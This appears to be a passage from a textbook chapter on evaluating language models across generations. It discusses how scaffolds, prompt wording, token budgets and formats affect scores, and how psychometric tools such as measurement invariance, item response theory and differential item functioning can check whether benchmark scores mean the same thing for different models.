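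Scaffold choice still matters a great deal for comparing models. GPT-5.5 led Opus by 21 points with ReAct and trailed it by 6 with the planner, actor and rater. If the interrupted attempts count as failures, GPT-5.5 leads with both scaffolds, but its lead still falls from 21 points with ReAct to 8 with the planner, actor and rater.

### Model effects and scaffold effects

Public leaderboards contain far more runs than any one experiment, but they can't easily separate models from scaffolds. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified with a form of item response theory:

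log-odds of solving a task = model + scaffold + pair − difficulty of the task

The "pair" term is the extra success or failure of a model in a particular scaffold, beyond what either would predict alone. Across all the runs, the model accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 38% and the pair for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so the effects of model and scaffold were hard to separate. Among the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computer-terminal tasks, the overlap was much greater and the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%.

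These percentages understate how much scaffolds matter when comparing generations, partly because variance is measured in squared units, which exaggerates the gap between large and small effects. On Terminal-Bench, the standard deviation in log-odds was 1.55 for models and 0.47 for scaffolds, so a typical scaffold difference was nearly a third as large as a typical model difference. A scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise an agent's chance of solving a task from 50% to about 62%. The models' share is also large because the leaderboards include very weak and very strong models. Successive releases usually differ by much less, so the scaffold can matter as much as the model.

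In *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, the model HY4 scored 11.0 points higher in one scaffold than in another. That gap was larger than the 5.1 points gained by replacing a smaller version of the model with HY4 in one scaffold, and larger than HY4's 6.0-point lead over a DeepSeek model in the other. Timeouts don't fully explain the gap between scaffolds, which was still 8.6 points among runs that finished on time.

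Other comparisons found smaller scaffold effects. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated that the best and worst models differed by 45 points across its benchmarks, and the best and worst scaffolds by 9. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three recent open models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks, and only Inkling's score changed much, by up to 7.5 points. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in the most basic scaffold and 1.3 million in another.

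If a scaffold helps some models more than others, testers can't correct for it by subtracting the same number of points from every score. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) tested for this on SWE-bench Verified and found that six of nine interactions between models and scaffolds were statistically significant. In one of them, EPAM's scaffold solved 95 more problems than SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 51 more with Claude Sonnet 4. The newer model's gain over the older one was therefore 44 problems (8.8 percentage points) larger with SWE-agent than with EPAM's scaffold. Part of this difference could come from scaffold updates, because leaderboard entries with the same scaffold name can use different versions.

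Faulty records can also be mistaken for interactions. Bulut found a Gemini run with a reported score of 69.6%, even though its detailed file marked every task as unsolved. Including this run and another faulty one would have raised the pair variance more than fivefold.

### When wording decides whether a model uses its tools

Tools might be expected to make comparisons more stable, since a program gives the same result however the tester words the question. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, found that they often do the reverse. They tested six open models under five wordings of the instructions, on questions about molecules, graphs, music, tables and mathematics. For each pair of models a and b, they measured how far the difference in accuracy moved between wordings:

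spread = largest value of (accuracy of a − accuracy of b) − smallest value

On the molecule questions, the models requested a tool by writing a line of text, and the tool could answer every question directly. The median spread across prompt wordings was 0.17 (17 percentage points). When the researchers put the tool's report in the prompt, the spread fell to 0.02. The models could use the report under any wording, but they did not always request the tool.

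A model's accuracy with tools can be written as

accuracy = a₀ + c × (a₁ − a₀)

where c is the share of questions on which it calls a tool, a₁ is its accuracy on those questions and a₀ is its accuracy on the rest. In the molecule questions, a₁ was between 97% and 100% under every wording, so accuracy depended mainly on c. For Qwen3-8B, c varied by 43 percentage points between wordings. If such a model is right 98% of the time with the tool and 50% without it, that variation alone moves its accuracy by 0.43 × 48, or about 21 points. Four of the 15 pairs of models changed places, with each model leading by more than 5 points under some wording. No pair did so without tools.

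When three of the models ran with their native tool interface, the request format their developers had built in, they called a tool on every molecule question and the extra spread disappeared. A different description of the tools had nearly the same effect on another group of three models. Neither result carries over to all tasks. On questions about financial tables, where the tools gave only intermediate values, some of the extra spread remained with the native interface.

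The largest improvement on graph questions came from reading the answer at a marked answer line instead of from the probabilities at the start of the reply. This change did not involve tools, and it cut the median spread from 0.25 to 0.05.

The largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, is from an older generation than the Qwen3 models, and its tool use varied the most with prompt wording. It called a tool on at most 3% of molecule questions when the prompt asked for the answer alone, and on at least 61% under the other wordings. The Qwen3 models with 14 billion or more parameters called tools under almost every wording. Newer models may therefore use tools more consistently, but one older model is little evidence of a trend.

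### Larger budgets and newer models

Most agents do better with more tokens, but how much better depends on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute, measured this by giving three successive generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5 models much larger token budgets than usual in one simple scaffold. When a conversation grew too long, the model summarised the earlier part and continued. It could also submit up to 999 answers, and a run counted as successful if any was correct.

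The table shows the average gain from raising the usual published budget (its upper end, where testers use a range) to the study's maximum.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Maximum tested | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
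| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Testers already use large budgets on the two software benchmarks, so there was little left to gain. HealthBench's usual budget is small, but increasing it more than 600-fold still had almost no effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the scaffold gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when it did not.

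A fixed budget understates newer models more than older ones if they gain more from extra tokens. Suppose the older model scores 40% with a million tokens and gains 5 points for every tenfold increase, while the newer one scores 50% and gains 15 (the numbers are invented). With a budget of B tokens,

matched gain = (50 − 40) + (15 − 5) × log₁₀(B / 1,000,000)

which is 10 points at a million tokens and 20 at ten million. A tester who stopped at a million would see half the difference.

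The study found this pattern on some benchmarks. It measured how fast each model's score rose with extra tokens after the model began solving tasks, and compared this with the model's release date using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every newer model has a steeper rise than every older one and 0 if there is no overall relationship. Kendall's τ was 0.94 for a set of 71 hacking challenges, 0.60 for both FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, and between −0.07 and 0.20 for the other three benchmarks. The hacking result is strong because it covers ten models. With six models, a τ of 0.60 means that the newer model has the steeper rise in 12 of the 15 pairs, and chance alone would produce a trend at least that strong, in either direction, about one time in seven. The FrontierMath sample also had only 12 problems.

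A fixed inference budget probably understates the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones on long hacking tasks, and perhaps in advanced mathematics and terminal work. There is no good evidence that it does so on medical advice, expert questions or SWE-Bench Pro. A newer model's advantage can still show on a small budget, because newer models tended to start solving tasks after fewer tokens.

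Splitting the budget into many short runs can instead favour older models. The researchers compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. With the split, average scores rose from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. Newer models tended to gain less from the split than older ones on all five benchmarks, and three of the four newest did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs. Measured progress can therefore look smaller when testers allow many short attempts than when they allow one long one, even if the total number of tokens is the same.

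All these scores credit a model's best answer, even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks. Crediting the best answer makes sense when users can check answers automatically, as with software tests, but otherwise it overstates what they get from the model.

Readers of published scores usually cannot correct for any of this. The researchers looked at 61 reports of results on these benchmarks, and 69% did not state a token budget.

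### Elicitation gains and model gains

In an early comparison from March 2024, METR (2024) ran agents based on GPT-3.5 Turbo and several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, web research and simple hacking. The base version of GPT-4, before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 version succeeded on 30% in the same basic scaffold. METR puts the gain at 26 points and calls it comparable to the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

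METR then tried to improve the agent with better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose the best of eight actions at each step. Together these raised the score from 30% to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. A careless scaffold could easily lower the score, however, and two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model.

METR calls both gains post-training enhancements, but only the 8 points came from the tester's changes. The 26 points came from OpenAI's training, which changed the model itself, so most people would count them as progress between versions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, an Epoch AI study from the same period, also grouped such methods together and found that some of them improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

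*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites METR for the claim that elicitation matters much more than the model version. METR's figures do not support this, since even the larger of its two elicitation gains only matched the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

*Frontier Lag* mainly examines the age and quality of the models tested in academic papers. Gringras and Salahshoor identified 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that tested language models. For 12,668 of these, they could compare the tested models with the best one available at the time, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

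Most papers don't say when they tested the models, so the researchers had to estimate the date. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Authors careful enough to report the date may also choose better models, so this smaller figure doesn't show that the main estimate is wrong, but it leaves the size of the gap quite uncertain.

The index compares models, so these gaps do not measure how well the papers elicited their models' capabilities. The evidence on elicitation is mostly about missing information. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on or off. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how nine shortcomings, such as an older model, no tools and a weak scaffold, could multiply to leave 12% of the best available performance. They warn that the shortcomings may not be independent and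 that four of the factors also include a change of model. The scaffold factor, for example, includes the step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet down to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the illustration contains the confound that a matched comparison is meant to remove.

### Does the scaffold count as part of the model?

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new scaffold works only with models that can follow a plan for hundreds of steps. The older model scores 30 in the old, simple scaffold and 5 in the new one, while the newer model scores 45 and 65. The matched gain is 15 points in the old scaffold and 60 in the new one. If each model uses the scaffold that suits it, the gain is 35. Averaging the two matched gains gives 37.5, but that average includes the older model's failure in a scaffold nobody would choose for it.

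One view is that the scaffold is a confound, because it is separate software and someone could later write a version that the older model can use. Scaffold designers also tend to work with the latest models. METR, for example, did most of its tuning on GPT-4 agents and then transferred the methods to GPT-3.5, and it warned that this may have exaggerated the gap between them. On this view, only a comparison in the same scaffold shows what changed in the model, and differences between scaffolds are noise. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses leaderboards in this way. Scaffold effects, like prompt effects, cancel out of a comparison only if all the models share them, so rankings of the models alone are less reliable than rankings of complete agents appear to be.

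The other answer is that using a scaffold is one of the model's abilities. Models learn in training to follow a long plan, ask for the right tool and recover from errors, and these skills are much of what makes a newer agent more useful. Testing the newer model only in the old scaffold would hide them. *DeltaScience* accordingly treats a specific model version in a specific scaffold version as the unit to evaluate. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a case study of the CORE-Bench benchmark, gives another reason to do so. The same model solved different tasks in different scaffolds, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each solved every task in at least one scaffold. Picking the best scaffold for each task, like picking the best prompt for each question, probably counts some lucky successes, so no real agent should be expected to score 100%.

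Whether to hold the scaffold fixed depends on what the tester wants to know. Someone forecasting what AI systems will do in practice needs the scores of complete agents, including gains from better scaffolds, while someone studying whether a new training method worked needs to use the same scaffold throughout.

When the older model fails in the new scaffold, the reason matters too. If it writes its tool requests in a different format, a small adapter could solve the problem, and the failure is weak evidence about its ability. If it still loses track of the plan after the tester has fixed the format, the model has a real weakness. Qwen2.5-72B's failure was of the first kind. It rarely called tools when the prompt asked for the answer alone, but Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that it called them under every wording once they removed that request.

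Results from developers' own scaffolds are harder to judge. In *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark about finding security flaws, Kimi-K2.6 scored 16.7% in its developer's scaffold and 3.7% in a neutral one, while Qwen3.7-Max scored 13.3% and 0.0%. Kimi-K2.6 made more tool calls in the neutral scaffold, so its lower score there was not simply due to doing less work. The developers may have trained these models in their own scaffolds, or just built better ones. If they trained the models in their own scaffolds, the neutral scaffold understates what customers get, and the developer's scaffold overstates how well the model would do in any other.

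## Measurement invariance: testing whether scores mean the same across generations

Even when two models run in the same scaffold with the same prompt and budget, a point on the test may not mean the same thing for both. Psychologists face the same problem when they compare groups of people. If pupils in one country do better on a mathematics test, they may know more mathematics, or the translation may have made the word problems easier to follow. Either explanation could produce the same total score, so psychologists study the pattern of answers across the items.

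Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* that a benchmark score is always an inference, because treating it as evidence of capability means assuming a theory of what capability is. Anyone who claims that one model generation is more capable than another assumes, among other things, that the test items work the same way for both. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance, and testers can check at least part of it.

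### Meredith's definition

The standard definition comes from the psychologist William Meredith in 1993. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply it to AI in a paper that mainly objects to giving language models tests designed for people. Write X for the scores on the items, θ for the ability that the test should measure, and g for the group a test-taker belongs to. The test is invariant if, for every ability and every group,

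F(X | θ, g) = F(X | θ)

where F is the probability distribution of the scores. Once you know a test-taker's ability, in other words, knowing the group tells you nothing more about the scores to expect. The groups may still differ in average ability. A benchmark on which newer models score 20 points higher can be perfectly invariant, provided that an old and a new model of equal ability would have the same chance on every item.

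The letter g can stand for the model's generation or the prompt format. A tester who gives every model the same prompt needs invariance across generations. The hypothetical laboratory also changed the prompt, so it needs invariance across formats too.

Sühr and colleagues think researchers can't assume invariance between language models, because developers train them on different data. MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. Suppose a new model gets 10% more of the law questions right and 10% fewer of the chemistry questions. Its MMLU score rises by about one point, but few people would call that a gain in general ability.

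### Four levels of invariance

Meredith's condition is too strict to test in one go, so psychologists usually break it into levels. They start from a factor model, a formula that treats each item or subtest as a noisy reading of the ability:

X_i = α_i + λ_i θ + ε_i

The intercept α_i is the expected score on item i when ability θ is 0. The loading λ_i is how many points the score rises per unit of ability, and ε_i is noise. Analysts fit the formula to both groups, then constrain more of its parameters to be equal across the groups at each step and check whether the fit gets clearly worse.

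| Level | What must be equal in both groups | What a tester may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of abilities, and which items depend on which ability | Only the general structure of the test |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How ability varies within each group, or how it rises with something else, such as training compute |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average ability |
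| Strict | Also the amount of noise | Raw scores, including their spread |

With noise that follows a bell curve, the strict level amounts to Meredith's definition for this formula. A comparison of generations needs at least the scalar level, because the average score of a group is

average of X_i = α_i + λ_i × (average of θ)

and a higher intercept raises it just as a higher ability does.

Suppose a benchmark has a reasoning part with a loading of 10 and a recall part with a loading of 5. If the newer models' ability is higher by 1, they gain 10 points on the first part and 5 on the second. Now suppose a more favorable format adds 4 points to each part, so the gains become 14 and 9. A rise in ability alone could not produce these gains, because it would raise the two scores in a ratio of 2 to 1. The scalar test fails, and the analyst knows that something besides ability has changed. But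 if the format adds 4 points to reasoning and 2 to recall, the gains are 14 and 7, exactly what a rise of 1.4 in ability would produce. The benchmark then passes the test, and the analyst mistakes the effect of the format for greater ability.

Psychologists have run this test on the rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century. *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (Wicherts et al., 2004) compared earlier and later groups in five datasets from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia. The intercepts were not equal. Later groups had gained more on some subtests, and less on others, than a rise in the underlying abilities could explain. Part of the increase may still have been a real gain in those abilities, but the total IQ score could not show how large that part was. The meaning of the scores had changed even though the IQ tests had stayed largely the same.

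### Right-or-wrong items

Most benchmark items have only two outcomes, right or wrong, and a straight line fits such data badly. Item response theory (IRT) uses an S-shaped curve instead. In its two-parameter version, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Here b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of answering correctly. The slope a is how sharply the item separates weak test-takers from strong ones. Slopes correspond to the loadings in the factor model, and difficulties to the intercepts. A three-parameter version adds a minimum probability of a correct answer to account for guessing, which matters on multiple-choice tests.

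An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if test-takers of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. The DIF is uniform if only the difficulty differs, since the item then favours the same group at every ability. If the slope differs, meaning that success rises faster with ability in one group, the groups' curves can cross. For example, an item might have a difficulty of 0 for both groups but a slope of 0.5 for older models and 2 for newer ones. At an ability of −1, older models would succeed 38% of the time and newer ones 12%. At an ability of +1, older models would succeed 62% of the time and newer ones 88%. The two groups could still have the same average score on the item.

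A typical DIF test goes as follows:

1. Record every model's answer to every item. Totals are not enough, which rules out a DIF test on Fan and colleagues' results.
2. Choose anchors, which here are items that probably work alike for both groups.
3. Estimate each item's difficulty separately in each group, then shift one group's scale until the anchors agree on average.
4. For every other item, subtract one group's difficulty from the other's and divide the result by its standard error.
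5. Correct for the number of items tested, since a 5% threshold would flag about 50 of 1,000 faultless items.
6. Remove any anchors that turn out to have DIF themselves, and repeat.
7. Read the flagged items to look for a cause.

A flagged item may still be a good one. If newer models are better at chemistry than their general ability would suggest, chemistry items will show DIF because the test measures more than one ability.

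### A friendlier format that looks like growth

A model with an ability of 0 has a 1 / (1 + e^0), or 0.50, chance of success on an item with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. If a clearer layout lowers the item's difficulty by 0.5, the same model's chance rises to 1 / (1 + e^−0.5), or 0.62. An analyst who assumes that the difficulty is still 0 will estimate the model's ability as 0.5 and report growth of 0.5, even though the model has not changed.

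If only this item had become easier, a DIF test could flag it, because the model would do better on it than on the rest of the test. But suppose the new layout lowers the difficulty of every item by 0.5. Then, for every item,

a(θ − (b − 0.5)) = a((θ + 0.5) − b)

The left side describes an unchanged model on easier items, and the right side describes a better model on unchanged items. Both give the same probability for every answer, so no amount of data from this test can distinguish them. The analysis therefore finds no DIF and counts the whole format effect as ability. The main limit of invariance testing as a check on format is that it misses formats that help equally on every item. It detects only those that help with some items more than others.

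Partial effects are ambiguous too. If the new format makes six of ten items easier by 0.5 while the models stay the same, the analyst's conclusion depends on which items serve as anchors.

| Items used as anchors | Estimated rise in ability | The six helped items | The other four items |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four the format did not help | 0 | Easier by 0.5 | Unchanged |
| All ten, on average | 0.3 | Easier by 0.2 | Harder by 0.3 |
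| The six the format helped | 0.5 | Unchanged | Harder by 0.5 |

All the rows fit the data equally well. An analyst who picks anchors by majority, on the reasonable assumption that most items work normally, would choose the last row and get the wrong answer.

In 1986, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tracks what American pupils know, showed a fall in reading scores at ages 9 and 17 that was too large to be believable after only two years. The 1984 and 1986 tests shared many items, which analysts used to put both years on one scale. But the 1986 booklets changed the order, context and timing of the items, including the shared ones.

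NAEP tested this in 1988 by giving the old and new booklets to randomly equivalent groups of pupils. Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick reported in 1990 that the changed test conditions explained much of the supposed decline. NAEP needed separate groups because a child who takes the same test twice may remember the questions. A language model starts each run afresh, so testers can give it the same items in both formats. Its ability cannot have changed between the two runs, so any overall shift in its scores must come from the format or from chance.

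Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored the same base models by answer letters and by completions. At equal compute, newer models had an advantage only when scored by letters. If that advantage was spread evenly over the questions, a differential item functioning (DIF) test on the letter answers alone would not have detected it.

### DIF between model families

The largest DIF study of language models compares model families instead of generations. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, used item-by-item results from between 1,823 and 5,000 open models on each of five benchmarks. They sorted the models into the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families and fitted

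log-odds of a correct answer = ability term + easiness of the item + family effect

The ability term allows for many abilities, up to 128 on some benchmarks, so a family that is generally strong in mathematics does not automatically show DIF on every mathematics item. An item's DIF is the gap between its highest and lowest family effects.

Zheng and Yang then asked whether DIF could determine which of two models ranks higher. They split the accounts that had uploaded the models into two halves. They used one half's models to find the 50% of items with the least DIF, balanced by subject and easiness, and rescored the other half's models on those items. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random sets of items of the same size and balance. The table covers pairs of models from different families whose original scores were within one point of each other.

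| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Order reversed on low-DIF items | Order reversed on random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BBH | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, when two models' scores differed by less than a point, the higher-scoring model was only slightly more likely than not to lead on the low-DIF items, even though those items made up half of the test. The overall rankings hardly changed, because only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs of models from different families changed places.

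Family differences explain only some of these reversals. On the four benchmarks with an effect, models from the same family also changed places about 10 points more often on low-DIF items than on random ones, so choosing items this way disturbs close rankings in general. The excess was 7 to 18 points larger for pairs from different families. A different method of adjusting for ability reduced the overall excess from 17–29 points to 8–23 points.

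The cause of the DIF remains unknown. Noise alone doesn't explain it, since the items with the most DIF in one half of the accounts overlapped with those in the other half by 32% to 39%, compared with 20% expected by chance. But two AI annotators labelled 250 pairs of high- and low-DIF items and found no type of content that clearly distinguished them. No family benefited on every benchmark, either. Zheng and Yang do not claim that the low-DIF items measure ability better, and their ability term may have missed some real differences between families.

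The study suggests that a gain of less than a point between generations could depend on which items the benchmark contains. A gain of 10 points is much safer from this problem. The evidence is indirect, however, because each family includes models of several generations. Keao Xu's *Benchmark drift* (2026), a student project at Stanford University, directly studied the stability of item parameters across generations. According to Zheng and Yang's survey of related work, it lacks both validation on held-out models and matched random controls. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* applies the method to humans and chatbots to find exam questions that are especially open to AI misuse.

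### Models that favour one answer

DIF tests need groups chosen in advance. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, let the pattern emerge from the data. They placed 1,348 models and 5,761 BBH items on a two-dimensional map, using the formula

log-odds of a correct answer = overall performance of the model + easiness of the item − distance between them

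A model is more likely to get an item right if the two are close together on the map. When Luo and colleagues labelled the map, items with the same correct answer often lay near each other. On one task, which asks whether a person in a chain of statements is telling the truth, the "Yes" items formed one cluster and the "No" items another.

The model BgGPT got all 122 "Yes" items right and all 128 "No" items wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. Each model probably gave the same answer to every item, even though their similar scores, 49% and 51%, look like the result of guessing.

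Such preferences can affect rankings. A Phi model and a DeepSeek model differed by only 14 correct answers in total, but on 2,158 items only one of them was right. Luo and colleagues estimated how much of each model's score came from doing better or worse depending on which answer was correct, then removed that amount. Phi fell from 396th place to 814th, and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th.

Those two moves are extreme, since the median model moved 61 places out of 1,348. They also depend on the convention that each model's answer effects average zero over 41 possible answers, 17 of which are numbers from a single counting task with only 250 items. DeepSeek did well at counting, so its effects on other answers had to be lower to balance the sum, and removing the effects raised its score. When the researchers estimated the effects separately for each task, the median move fell to 22 places.

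A separate experiment connects these preferences to the test format. Luo and colleagues gave 18 open models 2,399 multiple-choice items from four benchmarks and scored them in three ways:

| Options shown in the prompt | What the program compares |
|---|---|
| Without letters | The probabilities of the full answer texts |
| With letters | The probabilities of the full answer texts |
| With letters | The probabilities of the letters |

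Printing letters beside the options had little effect on the map. Comparing the letters' probabilities made items with the same correct letter cluster modestly more, by 0.06 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means that every neighbouring item has the same answer. When the researchers reassigned the letters, the models kept the same option in 57% of cases and the same letter in 19%, so they were not simply choosing a favourite letter.

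The team then tried to remove the letter effects statistically, but this did not make up for the choice of format. The adjustment moved the ranking further from the one produced by scoring plain text, lowering the correlation from 0.98 to 0.88 for the 17 models in the main comparison. Text scoring is not necessarily the better standard, but the result suggests that a statistical adjustment is a poor substitute for a run in the other format.

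### Translation as a change of presentation

Translating a question, like changing its prompt format, is supposed to leave its content unchanged. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested about 100 instruction-tuned models on two translated benchmarks. MGSM has 250 grade-school maths problems in 11 languages, and their version of Global MMLU has 400 questions in each of 7 languages. Their anchors were the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. They then compared every other item's difficulty with its difficulty in English.

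| Benchmark | Items with DIF, average | Range between languages | Average shift in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 48.3% | 34% to 63% | 1.14 |
| Global MMLU | 31.8% | 21% to 69% | 1.50 |

These shifts are two to three times the 0.5 in the worked example. Across both benchmarks, the average shift changed a 50% chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. Swahili had the highest rate of DIF on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest rate on MGSM.

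A change of layout would probably cause much less DIF than translation does. Translations contain errors and unfamiliar names, and a model may be good at arithmetic but poor at Telugu. The figures are more relevant to studies that rewrite whole questions, such as Thakur and colleagues' study, than to those that change only colons and spaces.

The DIF test also removes each language's overall difficulty before it examines single items. If Swahili made every problem harder by the same amount, the test would find no DIF. This suits translators, who want to find the items that need a better translation, but someone testing prompt formats wants to know the overall shift. Dhar and colleagues' data include that shift, because the same models answered in every language and readers can compare their average scores directly.

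Model rankings on MGSM changed little even though many items showed DIF. The researchers used one language's results to choose the most informative half of the problems, and the models' ranking on that half typically had a correlation of about 0.95 with their ranking on the full test in another language. Rankings can stay stable because items that become harder and items that become easier partly cancel out, and because many shifts affect all the models. The correlation was lower on Global MMLU, at 0.88 with the simplest form of IRT and 0.73 with the three-parameter form.

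Slopes varied between languages much more than difficulties did. On a scale where 1 means all languages put the items in the same order, difficulties scored about 0.53 on MGSM and slopes 0.19. The slopes therefore fail even at the metric level, which analysts usually expect to be the easier one to pass. Slopes are hard to estimate, but Dhar and colleagues fitted them on separate halves of the models within each language and found strong agreement between the two sets of estimates, so estimation error is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

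### How many models does a test need?

Human test developers can usually recruit thousands of people. A generation of language models contains far fewer, and this limits what a DIF test can find. If N models each have about an even chance on an item, the standard error of its estimated difficulty is roughly

1 / √(N × 0.5 × 0.5) = 2 / √N

Comparing two generations multiplies this by √2. The table shows the smallest difference in difficulty that would be statistically significant for a single item, before any correction for testing many items.

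| Models in each generation | Smallest significant shift | Equivalent change from a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.75 | To 85% |
| 30 | 1.01 | To 73% |
| 100 | 0.55 | To 64% |
| 400 | 0.28 | To 57% |

With about 123 models in each generation, the test would detect a shift of 0.5, as in the worked example, only about half the time. Running one model many times measures that model more precisely but doesn't increase the number of models in the sample.

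These figures are optimistic, because they treat every model as independent. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and point out that many entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. They behave more like siblings than strangers. Suppose that 100 models come from 10 base models, with 10 versions of each, and that versions of the same base model have a correlation of 0.5 in how they answer an item, beyond what their ability explains. They then carry as much information as

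100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 18

independent models. Treating all 100 as independent makes the standard errors too small and flags too many items. This may have inflated the DIF rates for translated benchmarks, although most of the shifts there were large. Zheng and Yang reduced the problem by limiting how many models each account could contribute and by keeping accounts together when they split the data.

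IRT also assumes that items are independent once you account for a model's ability, so its answer to one item doesn't help predict its answer to another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which favours wider use of IRT, concedes that some AI benchmarks may violate this assumption. Hardy and colleagues found such violations on the leaderboard under every structure of abilities they tried. When items are dependent, a benchmark with 1,000 items contains less information than its length suggests.

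It is also unclear which population the models represent. Nobody can draw a random sample of language models the way a survey can draw one of adults. Sühr and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed whether a model counts as one individual or as a population, given how much its answers change with the prompt. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) doubts that the usual statistical tests for factor models carry over from people to language models.

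Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, measured how much these departures matter. They took realistic item parameters and ability distributions from six benchmarks, simulated answers under 18,000 sets of conditions, and checked whether four common estimation methods recovered the original values. The classical methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. Faster methods could handle the size, but could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. Comparisons between generations tend to have both problems, since they often include few models, and the models from each period may form a separate cluster of ability.

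Their warning applies more strongly to DIF than to other uses of IRT. Bulut followed Jiang and colleagues' advice to simulate data like one's own before trusting the results. He simulated 160 leaderboards with 15 models and 6 scaffolds each. The estimated task difficulties had a correlation of 0.96 with the true ones, which is good enough for choosing easy and hard tasks. But the true difficulties had a standard deviation of 1.5, so the typical error was still about 0.4 per task, nearly as large as the shift of 0.5 that a DIF test might be used to detect.

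A tester with too few models to examine single items can check all the items together. *Discovery*, another chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, describes how to estimate the item parameters from models released before a cutoff date and then hold them fixed for later models. The tester estimates each later model's abilities from some of its answers and predicts the rest. If the predictions are clearly worse than those for held-out earlier models, the items probably work differently for the new generation. Like a DIF test, this check would miss a format that helped the later models equally on every item, because their estimated abilities would rise and the predictions would still be good.

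Testing the same models in two formats avoids most of these difficulties, because it requires no sample from a population and no estimates of item difficulty. Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions in both formats and that 20% of its answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The standard error of the change in its score is about

√(0.2 / 1,000) = 0.014, or 1.4 points

It is about 2 points for the difference between two models' changes, so a format-by-generation interaction of 6 points, like the invented laboratory's, would be clearly detectable with only two models. The tester would still not know from the result which format measures ability better.

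## Building evaluations that stay comparable across generations

Testers can separate the effect of a format change from a gain in ability by running the older and newer models in both formats. This works only while the older model is still available, so they need to prepare for the comparison before they change anything.

### Choose a target and freeze the test

A tester first has to choose whether to test all models with the same prompts or compare each model's best performance. The first option requires a fixed set of prompts, while the second requires fixed rules for the search: which prompts or scaffolds to try, how many trials to give each model, and which practice questions to use when selecting the best prompt or scaffold.

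METR's best-known measurements of AI agents come closer to measuring best performance. The score is a time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on software tasks that the agent completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff try a new model on a small development set, choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then run the model on a separate, larger set of tasks, which removes most of the luck of tuning from the published score.

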